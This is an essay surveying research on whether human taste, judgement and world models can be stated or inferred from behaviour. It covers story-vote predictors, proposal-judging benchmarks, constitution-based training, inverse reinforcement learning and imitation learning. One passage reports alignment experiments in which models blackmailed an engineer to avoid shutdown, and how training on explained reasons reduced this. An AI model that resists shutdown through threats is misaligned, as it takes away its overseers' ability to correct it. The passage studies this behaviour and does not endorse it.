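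Criteria such as "misdirection" worked well for humour when a language model applied them, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest domains to put into words. Programs alone captured much less. In mathematics, surprisingly, programs that checked whether an answer was correct barely predicted which answer people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55, whereas written criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65. Training a model only to be correct would therefore leave out much of what the people asking wanted.

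Popular votes were harder to capture than the choices of editors and juries. Criteria captured only 57 per cent of the story votes, but there was no gap for an expert list of the year's best very short fiction. Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues note that this would be expected from Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community, but they did not test that explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that a crowd contains groups with different tastes, so no single list suits everyone. However, when the researchers tried separate criteria for separate groups, such as the genres within a forum, the gap barely changed.

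### What a model might lose by following the list

If stated criteria miss part of what people like, choosing by those criteria should sometimes pick the wrong text. Spangher and colleagues tested this on groups of texts from which people had already chosen, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the trained network matched people's choices more often than the criteria did. When the two disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the network was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

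The researchers then asked what would happen if a company optimised a model for the stated criteria. For each writing prompt, they had three language models write 18 stories under various instructions, added the human stories, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the story the network ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the story the criteria ranked highest was at only about the 60th percentile in the network's. So a story chosen for its unstated qualities tends to do fairly well on the stated ones, but the reverse is less true.

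For a prompt about a necromancer, the top choice by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The network's top choice was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice around tenth out of 22. Across more than 7,000 generated stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the network favoured rhythm, subtext and ambiguity.

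Spangher and colleagues conclude that optimising for stated criteria loses unstated preferences. The evidence for this is thin because no person rated the generated stories and the researchers did not train a model on either score. Nobody knows whether readers would have preferred the stories that scored highest on the criteria or those the network scored highest. Some of the asymmetry comes from the set-up, because the network's inputs include the criteria scores, but those scores do not depend on the network. The result on human texts is better evidence that the criteria leave out something people care about.

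### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

The 43 per cent is a difference between two predictors that remained after Spangher and colleagues ruled out a number of other explanations. They explicitly do not claim that it is the share of literary taste that people cannot put into words, which may be larger or smaller.

It may be larger because no novelist or editor wrote criteria for the study. Biederman and Shiffrar needed an expert to show them where to look before they could describe the difference between male and female chicks, and an automatic search might miss such a contrast. It may be smaller because the network still had more to learn. Its accuracy was still rising as the researchers gave it more stories, while the criteria had almost stopped improving.

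The gap also depends on who reads the criteria. One of the best predictors of a joke's success was a criterion about whether people would share it. That criterion is useless to someone with no idea what people share, but a language model was trained on enough of the internet to apply it. With a less informed reader, the same words would have captured less, and the gap would have looked bigger. The usefulness of the advice about watching people's elbows also depends on what the reader already knows.

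Two people compared 50 texts with large gaps from each task against texts with small gaps, and often noticed novelty, clear writing or a twist. None of these is hard to name. "Prefer stories unlike the others on the forum" is a good criterion, but a judge that reads one story can't easily tell how unusual it is, whereas the trained network has seen tens of thousands. Spangher and colleagues count this familiarity as part of what people absorb from a community, but it is different from something people can't put into words. For premise 3, the study shows that a long and carefully tested list left out much of what predicts readers' votes, at least on stories. It doesn't show that readers would be unable to add what was missing.

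The network also does not provide what the list lacks in a form that people can use. It predicts votes but does not show what readers believed or wanted, so researchers have to infer that by other means.

### Judging research proposals

Votes on stories are plentiful, but many expert judgements leave few records. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where a poor choice of project can waste months. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

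At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion helped, partly because some researchers had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgements that researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of these labels.

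The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were close to chance. There were so few pairs that each score could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models had the same written rubric as the researchers. Most did better with it than without it, but they still fell short of the researchers. They sometimes failed to apply a criterion even though it was written down. They were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but when both proposals answered the same question, their explanations suggested that they did so in 42 per cent of cases. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

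Examples of researchers' earlier preferences did not reliably help either, improving only some models' scores. The models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Learning from a few examples in a prompt is much weaker than training on tens of thousands of stories, so we can infer little from this result about what a trained network could do.

The labels are quick impressions, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues) found a similar weakness with a much larger set of 1,099 real proposals from a machine-learning conference. Twelve models approved unsound proposals 74 per cent of the time on average. Telling them to be stricter mostly made them reject more of the sound ones as well.

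Models do far better at safety research when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train deception and nine other faults out of a model, using public tests to measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

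### Teaching a model the reasons

The strongest evidence in favour of stating criteria comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values and character that is used directly in training. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

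In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations change a model's behaviour. They put models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 per cent of cases.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then had a model write new examples under instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these examples also refused, but more often explained why. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

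In a quite different set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with the constitution. This set produced the same improvement as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

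In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these were related to blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had not merely memorised it.

These results count against the idea that a model can learn judgement only from examples of it. Examples of the right behaviour did little until someone added the reasons. The rewritten answers may have been better in other ways too, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models. A model that passes these tests could also still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test.

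The constitution cannot contain everything the model needs to behave well. At the five bits a word used earlier for English, its 20,000 words hold about 100,000 bits, and a person could dictate them in less than three hours. It probably works because the model has already learned much about honesty, blackmail and embarrassment from other people's writing, and the document specifies which parts of that knowledge to act on. Kutasov and colleagues similarly hoped that training on some of a character's traits would bring out the rest. If this is right, stated reasons work on a language model much as advice works on an adult, and would be of little use to a machine without that background knowledge.

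Stated criteria also don't always carry over to new contexts. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

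The blackmail tests also require much less fine judgement than the story votes, because nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer. Choosing between two competent stories, or two plausible research proposals, depends on small differences that people weigh but haven't settled on words for. A harder test of a constitution could use dilemmas where thoughtful people hesitate. Researchers could collect many people's verdicts on such cases, train one model on the written reasons and another on the verdicts, and see which better predicts the verdicts on new cases.

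## Inferring a person's world model from behaviour

Researchers have also tried to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. But an action depends on what a person expects to happen, what she wants, and how she gets from these to a decision, and observers see only the action. Behaviour usually fits many combinations of beliefs, wants and ways of deciding, so a model of the person is usually not identifiable, meaning that the available data also fit other models.

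### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever

p × h > c

where p is how likely she thinks rain is, h is how much she would mind getting wet, and c is how much she minds carrying the umbrella. One woman thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and puts the harm of getting wet at 10. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 0.5 and puts the harm at 4. Both products are 2, so both women take an umbrella when carrying it costs them less than 2, and leave it at home when it costs more. An observer could watch them for years, with light umbrellas and heavy ones, and never find out which of them expects more rain.

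The difference becomes visible when the women get new information. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella is 1.5, and both women read a forecast they trust, which puts the chance of rain at 0.3. The first woman's expected benefit from carrying her umbrella is now 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she takes it. Her neighbour's is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she leaves hers behind. An observer who had mixed up their beliefs would have predicted their behaviour correctly on every earlier day but wrongly on this one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that two explanations can fit all of someone's past behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour in a new environment.

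More data of the same kind helps very little. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that in a standard statistical model of choice, choices under uncertainty depend only on the combined effect of beliefs and values, so samples of realistic size barely separate the two.

A bet with known stakes can separate them. Suppose someone offers each woman a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. The ticket is worth £10 × 0.2 = £2 to the first woman and £10 × 0.5 = £5 to her neighbour, so only the neighbour buys at £3. An experimenter can vary the price to find where each woman stops buying, then divide that price by £10 to get her probability of rain. How much she minds getting wet no longer matters, because the experimenter has set what she stands to win.

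This assumes that £10 is worth the same to her on a wet day as on a dry one, and that she doesn't enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a more careful version in two steps. The experimenter first offers her choices that don't depend on the uncertain event, which show how much she values each outcome. The experimenter then has her choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, which shows how likely she thinks the event is.

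The bets also have to be fine-grained enough to show how strongly someone believes something. In one type of experiment, people see a sample and guess which of two sources it came from. Someone who thinks the first source is 60 per cent likely and someone who thinks it is 95 per cent likely will both choose it. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that people who respond far too strongly or too weakly to evidence can make the same guesses as a perfect reasoner. Researchers can distinguish these people from a perfect reasoner only if people's choices are somewhat noisy and the experiment includes cases where one source is almost certain from the start.

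Researchers seldom know what is at stake for a person in everyday life, but in sport they sometimes do. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They then inferred from where each player aimed how that player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. To do this, they also had to assume that these beliefs followed a fairly simple formula.

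That second assumption was necessary because beliefs contain much more information than behaviour does. Suppose a small world has ten situations, with three possible actions in each. A complete record of a person's behaviour gives the probability of each action in each situation. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers per situation are enough, or 20 in all. The person's beliefs about which situation each action leads to take 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 numbers, before counting what they want, so the 20 numbers from behaviour can't determine them.

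Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their actions, usually makes the same assumption. This can work very well. Rawat and Rust report that Google used records of 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the assumption is useless for inferring a person's world model, because it replaces that model with the real world. It would imply that the students who drew balls flying off pendulums in straight lines understood the physics and wanted to draw the wrong path.

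### Any goal can fit any behaviour

The umbrella example assumes that both women choose sensibly, given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. To make the task as easy as possible, they supposed that the observer already knows how the world works and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

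Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's goals into actions her "planner". It includes her reasoning, biases and false beliefs, so her world model is part of it. The observer has to split her behaviour into goals and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goals and produce the observed behaviour.

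One reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists do this routinely, and it often lets them draw conclusions they otherwise couldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that contains it. The table applies their argument to a woman who usually takes her umbrella when it looks like rain but sometimes forgets.

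| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Fairly well, with some human errors |
| To get wet | Fairly badly, so that she usually does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever her goals are |
| To perform exactly the actions she performs | Perfectly, looking only at the next action |

Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last two explanations add only a few lines of code to this description. The first also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. A preference for short programs would therefore tend to favour an explanation nobody believes.

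The second explanation, which is even more awkward, puts a minus sign in front of both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation. The minus signs cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. A preference for simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to stay dry from someone who wants to get wet.

The results hold only for "reasonable" languages, because a programmer could design a strange one in which the sensible explanation happens to be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. They conjecture that it is, based on how complicated human biases are. The reversed explanation does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot determine what someone wants.

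People nevertheless work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. But in one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

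This limits how far behavioural traces can replace statements, though a few statements may be enough to supply the missing assumptions. Many of these are easy to put into words, such as "people would rather be dry" or "tennis players want to win". Someone who can't describe her world model can usually say what she was trying to do, which is what the observer lacks. The observer still has to assume that she means what she says.

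### Playing as if gravity were weaker

If a researcher knows what people are trying to do, and assumes that they choose fairly well by their own lights, then their mistakes become evidence about their beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on this idea. They assume that the probability of an action a in a situation s is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a))

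where Q(s, a) is how well the person expects things to go if she takes that action. If one action scores a point higher than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to take it. Q depends on the goal, which the researchers set, and on what she believes her actions will do. The program searches for the beliefs that make her recorded actions most probable. It doesn't require those beliefs to be true.

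A person's actions usually fit several sets of beliefs equally well. If she has only ever tried to reach one place, her actions are consistent with the belief that everything she does will take her straight there. To narrow the possibilities, Reddy and colleagues recorded people pursuing several different goals, because beliefs that explain actions towards one goal may not explain actions towards another. They also restricted the search to beliefs in which each action has an outcome that some action could really have produced. Both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate in tests on simulated players, whose true beliefs the researchers knew.

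Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft between two flags, which could be in any of nine places. Players crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game with weaker forces.

Reddy and colleagues used the recovered beliefs to help the players. Each time a player pressed a key, the software inferred where she expected the spacecraft to go, then fired whichever engines would take it there. Players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

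This is good evidence that the recovered model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. A player who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls, but can't react in time, will also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know how things work but plan with a simpler model because the full one takes too much thought. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped any beginner.

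The recovered models were also very small, with at most seven adjustable numbers, such as engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false solutions. They also tested a method that tried to infer goals and beliefs together, and it did better than chance but much worse than their own.

### Reading a world model off a competent agent

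*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about agents, meaning anything that receives a goal and chooses actions. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy (the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation) must contain an accurate model of its environment, and there is a procedure for extracting that model.

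The procedure is a series of bets with known stakes. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find out whether the robot has learned this. She tells it to push the door 100 times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm first, in which case the door must open at most k times, or raise its right arm first, in which case the door must open more than k times.

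The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its first movement shows which result it treats as more likely. A competent robot raises its right arm when k is 50, because the door will probably open more than 50 times, and its left when k is 80. If the researcher increases k one step at a time, a perfect robot switches arms at 70, and she estimates the probability as 70/100 = 0.7. By repeating this for every situation, action and outcome, she can build a complete table of what each action leads to without looking inside the robot.

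Real agents make mistakes, which blur the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the goal, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. A δ of 0.1 means that the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best achievable. A hundred pushes count as 201 steps, so for the sticky door the error is at most √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.05. Making the goal four times as long roughly halves this limit.

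For rare events, the same limit allows a large error relative to the probability. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, the error could be about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. A very competent agent can therefore know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

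They tested the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem supports Premise 1, that people rely on an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues present it as an answer to Brooks's idea that the world can serve as its own model, since an agent with no model could not be competent at so many long tasks. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

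Nobody could run this procedure on a person, though, because it needs an agent that adopts any goal it receives, however pointless, and pursues it for hundreds of steps. People get bored, and they have goals of their own. The theorem also assumes a world with a finite number of situations, whose rules never change and which the agent can observe completely. People observe only part of their world. At a party, for example, they can't see what another guest is about to do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but people still wouldn't pursue arbitrary goals for hundreds of steps.

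The original theorem also recovers the true probabilities, which a competent agent must have learned, rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers those beliefs by assuming that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, even if the model is wrong. This assumption is weaker than the one economists usually make, but people violate it too. The students who caught a ball with a bucket and then drew its path wrongly had no single model that fitted both tasks, so bets about the catch might have revealed different beliefs from bets about the drawing.

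### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists who study large numbers of people usually give them a much simpler task. Martin Hebart and colleagues show people pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer, and ask which is the odd one out, without requiring a reason. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* explains that two objects count as similar if people tend to leave them together whatever the third object is.

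According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the collection has reached 4.7 million judgements on 1,854 objects. These cover less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three, so a program has to find a pattern that extends to the rest. The program describes each object by a list of 66 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until the objects people leave together have similar lists. The resulting lists predict people's judgements very well. Researchers could usually tell what a number stood for, such as "red", "round" or "animal-related", by looking at the objects that scored highest on it.

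The participants never had to name these dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same method to materials, using 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs to find 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

The judgements do not fully determine the dimensions. If the program treats each list as a point in space and compares objects by their positions, rotating all the points together changes none of the comparisons. The rotated axes would predict people's choices equally well, but might mix redness with roundness. To avoid this, the researchers require every number to be zero or positive, and most of them to be close to zero. These requirements are sensible, but the researchers did not derive them from the data.

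People's judgements also depend on the instructions they get. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* gave different groups different instructions for judging 190 objects, and built separate models of how the objects look, what they are for, and where people find them. An egg might belong with a light bulb when people judge by appearance, and with a frying pan when they judge by where they find objects.

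All this is knowledge about how objects resemble each other, which is only a small part of a world model. A list of dimensions might record that an egg is round, pale and edible, but it doesn't predict what happens when a cook hits the egg against a soft clay bowl.

### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made the broadest attempt so far to predict what people will do. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur. They left the original weights unchanged and trained new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

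Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, using the same −log p error that engineers use to train language models. Its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned about 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

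Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. In another, people chose among three slot machines, and Centaur's error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model. However, the specialised model was at a disadvantage in the second comparison because it had been fitted to a task with two machines.

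Critics doubt that Centaur works much like a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that the model could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues found these differences in their own tests, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes a more specific criticism. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from all her earlier ones, and someone who has chosen the left-hand machine nine times will probably choose it again. Simulating a whole session without a person's choices to work from is a harder test. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur did this in a humanlike way in three experiments, but the critics found that it often did not. One of their examples was a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which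 people have to notice when the sorting rule changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur.

Other critics question what Centaur's successes would mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that would produce the behaviour. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur is given a story about someone who took part in one of the 160 experiments and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself.

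These objections may not matter much to someone who wants a machine to predict people's choices, but they matter more to someone who wants to know what people believe. Even a perfect Centaur would only predict what a person would do in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer already knows.

### Turning choices into short programs

Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation they can read. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

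The researchers turned this into a formula, and it fitted people's choices better than the three strategies from the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the formula to always weigh both the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability, its score improved to 71.7.

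A one-sentence rule could now predict people's choices as well as a network with 70 billion weights. The articulability gap, described earlier for stories, had disappeared. But this was an unusually easy case, because each choice involved only eight ratings and, as in Morris and colleagues' study of homes, the researchers knew that nothing else about the options could matter.

Other researchers have automated the whole search. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes how several groups do this. A language model writes a short program that might explain the behaviour, and the researchers fit it to data from people or animals. A program for the slot machines might contain the line

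new estimate = old estimate + a × (payout − old estimate)

where a is a number that says how fast the person learns. If she expects a payout of 0.5, receives 1, and has an a of 0.2, she now expects 0.6. This is a tiny world model, because it states what she expects a machine to pay. Researchers can recover it from her choices because they know the stakes: she is playing for points, and more points are better.

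A search of this kind can easily produce programs that predict well but make no psychological sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system called DisCo that is designed to prevent this. DisCo keeps the best programs from each round and has a language model vary them. It also rejects programs with invalid structure and removes redundant parameters, whose values the data can't determine. On three tasks, the programs it found predicted behaviour about as well as models specialists had designed for those tasks.

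Suppose a program for predicting whether the woman takes an umbrella contains one number for the chance of rain and another for the harm of getting wet, and uses them only by multiplying them together. Data on her choices can't separate the two, so the sensible repair is to replace them with their product, 2. The shorter program predicts the same choices and assumes nothing the data don't support, but it no longer contains any belief about rain. To recover that belief, a researcher would have to offer her a bet on rain or ask her how much she minds getting wet. An engineer who only wants a machine to take an umbrella when she would can skip this step and have it copy her actions.

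## Learning bodily and practical skill from recordings

Engineers also teach robots to use their hands mainly by having them copy people's actions, because people can say little about how they use their own hands. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

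A common explanation is that evolution has refined perception and movement for many millions of years but abstract reasoning only recently, so the skills that feel effortless are the most elaborate. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, linked this pattern to self-knowledge: "we're least aware of what our minds do best". This fits the earlier finding that practice makes the steps of a skill harder to report.

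*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (Meta AI, 2022) compares a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with the self-driving systems of the time, which needed millions of labelled examples and practice runs. But the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning how objects move. LeCun hoped machines could learn the same background knowledge mostly by watching video, and less often by acting. Researchers have since collected enough video to test this.

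### What a recording contains

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot's arms remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. The recordings show what the robot's own body did, but each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) report in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* that even the largest robot datasets cover only a few hundred scenes. Some collections of movement data are nonetheless very long. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) cites a Xiaomi project with more than 100,000 hours.

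First-person video needs only a camera on someone's head. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, assembled 50,000 hours of people handling things, in about 36 million clips, and mention a company, Dyna Robotics, that has used a million hours. Software then estimates where the hands are in each frame. Ma and colleagues reduce each hand to eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation, and one for how open the hand is. To get the last one, they measure the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger and calculate

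openness = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If the fingertips are 1 centimetre apart in a closed hand and 11 in an open one, a hand holding an egg 6 centimetres wide scores 0.5, whether the person is holding it gently or is about to crush it. Other projects record more of the hand. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 numbers for each hand, covering the wrist and all five fingertips, but none of them measures force either. The hand also tends to hide from view the place where it touches the object.

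Video contains some evidence of what people pay attention to. *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that people move their heads to look for things and to see around obstacles, so the camera's movement partly records their search. But Ma and colleagues treat most head and body movement as irrelevant to the task and leave it out of the actions their model learns.

A recording of the woman with the coffee would show her walking past the table, but not that she had considered going behind the sofa and rejected that route because of the dog. If she had stopped to think, the pause might also be missing, because Ma and colleagues trim periods when the hands are still and discard clips that are mostly inactive. This makes sense for teaching arm movements, but people make some decisions while their hands are still.

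### From a recording to a movement

Imitation learning trains a machine to do what a person did in the same situation. In its simplest form it has four steps.

1. Engineers record many pairs, each consisting of a situation (usually camera images and an instruction) and the action the expert took in it.
2. A network receives a recorded situation and outputs an action.
3. An algorithm measures how far this action is from the expert's, often by squaring the difference, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.
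4. After training, the robot carries out the network's action, takes a new picture, and feeds it back to the network for the next action.

Recent systems usually train on human video first and then on a smaller set of robot demonstrations, because a robot's arms and hands differ from a person's. Many predict a short sequence of movements at once. Some, called world-action models, also learn to predict the next few frames of video.

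Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary training by prediction. Step 4 is different because a robot's movement changes what it sees next, while a language model's guess about the next word doesn't change the text it is learning from.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a network makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps in situations like those in the recordings. A mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, such as a cup tilted at an odd angle. The network has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

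Let ε be the error rate and T the number of steps. There are T chances to make the first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε, and a first mistake can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

T × ε × T = εT²

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 errors, as many as there are steps in the task. This bound is loose, since the exact worst case is about 37 errors. But the T² term matters for longer tasks, because doubling the length doubles both the number of opportunities to make a mistake and the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

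In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy. The machine attempts the task, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the machine got itself into. Engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain the network, and repeat. If the network then errs on 1 per cent of steps in the situations it reaches by its own actions, the expected number of errors is only

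εT = 0.01 × 100 = 1

A single irreversible error can still ruin the task, as when a robot drops an egg. The method also requires the expert to judge situations she would never have caused, though she can do this by taking the controls, without explaining anything.

Ordinary video of skilled people contains few such corrections, and the usual filtering may remove some of them. Yuan and colleagues got better results when they kept only clips of complete actions with a visible goal and finish. This filter probably excludes many failed attempts, which are the recordings most likely to show how people recover.

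### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also copy an expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues illustrated this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because she sees a pedestrian, but in the recordings the light is on in nearly every frame in which she is already braking, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. A network can therefore predict her actions very well with the rule "brake if the light is on". When the network drives the car, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. The network would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

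De Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. In the notation that Oh uses for Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning, the recordings show that

P(driver brakes | light on)

is close to 1. What matters is

P(driver brakes | do(light on))

which is the probability that she would brake if someone switched the light on by other means. It is no higher than usual. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light and the brake go together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to narrow down the possible causes by letting the machine drive and seeing how well it did, or by asking the expert what she would do in chosen situations.

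### What more video has improved

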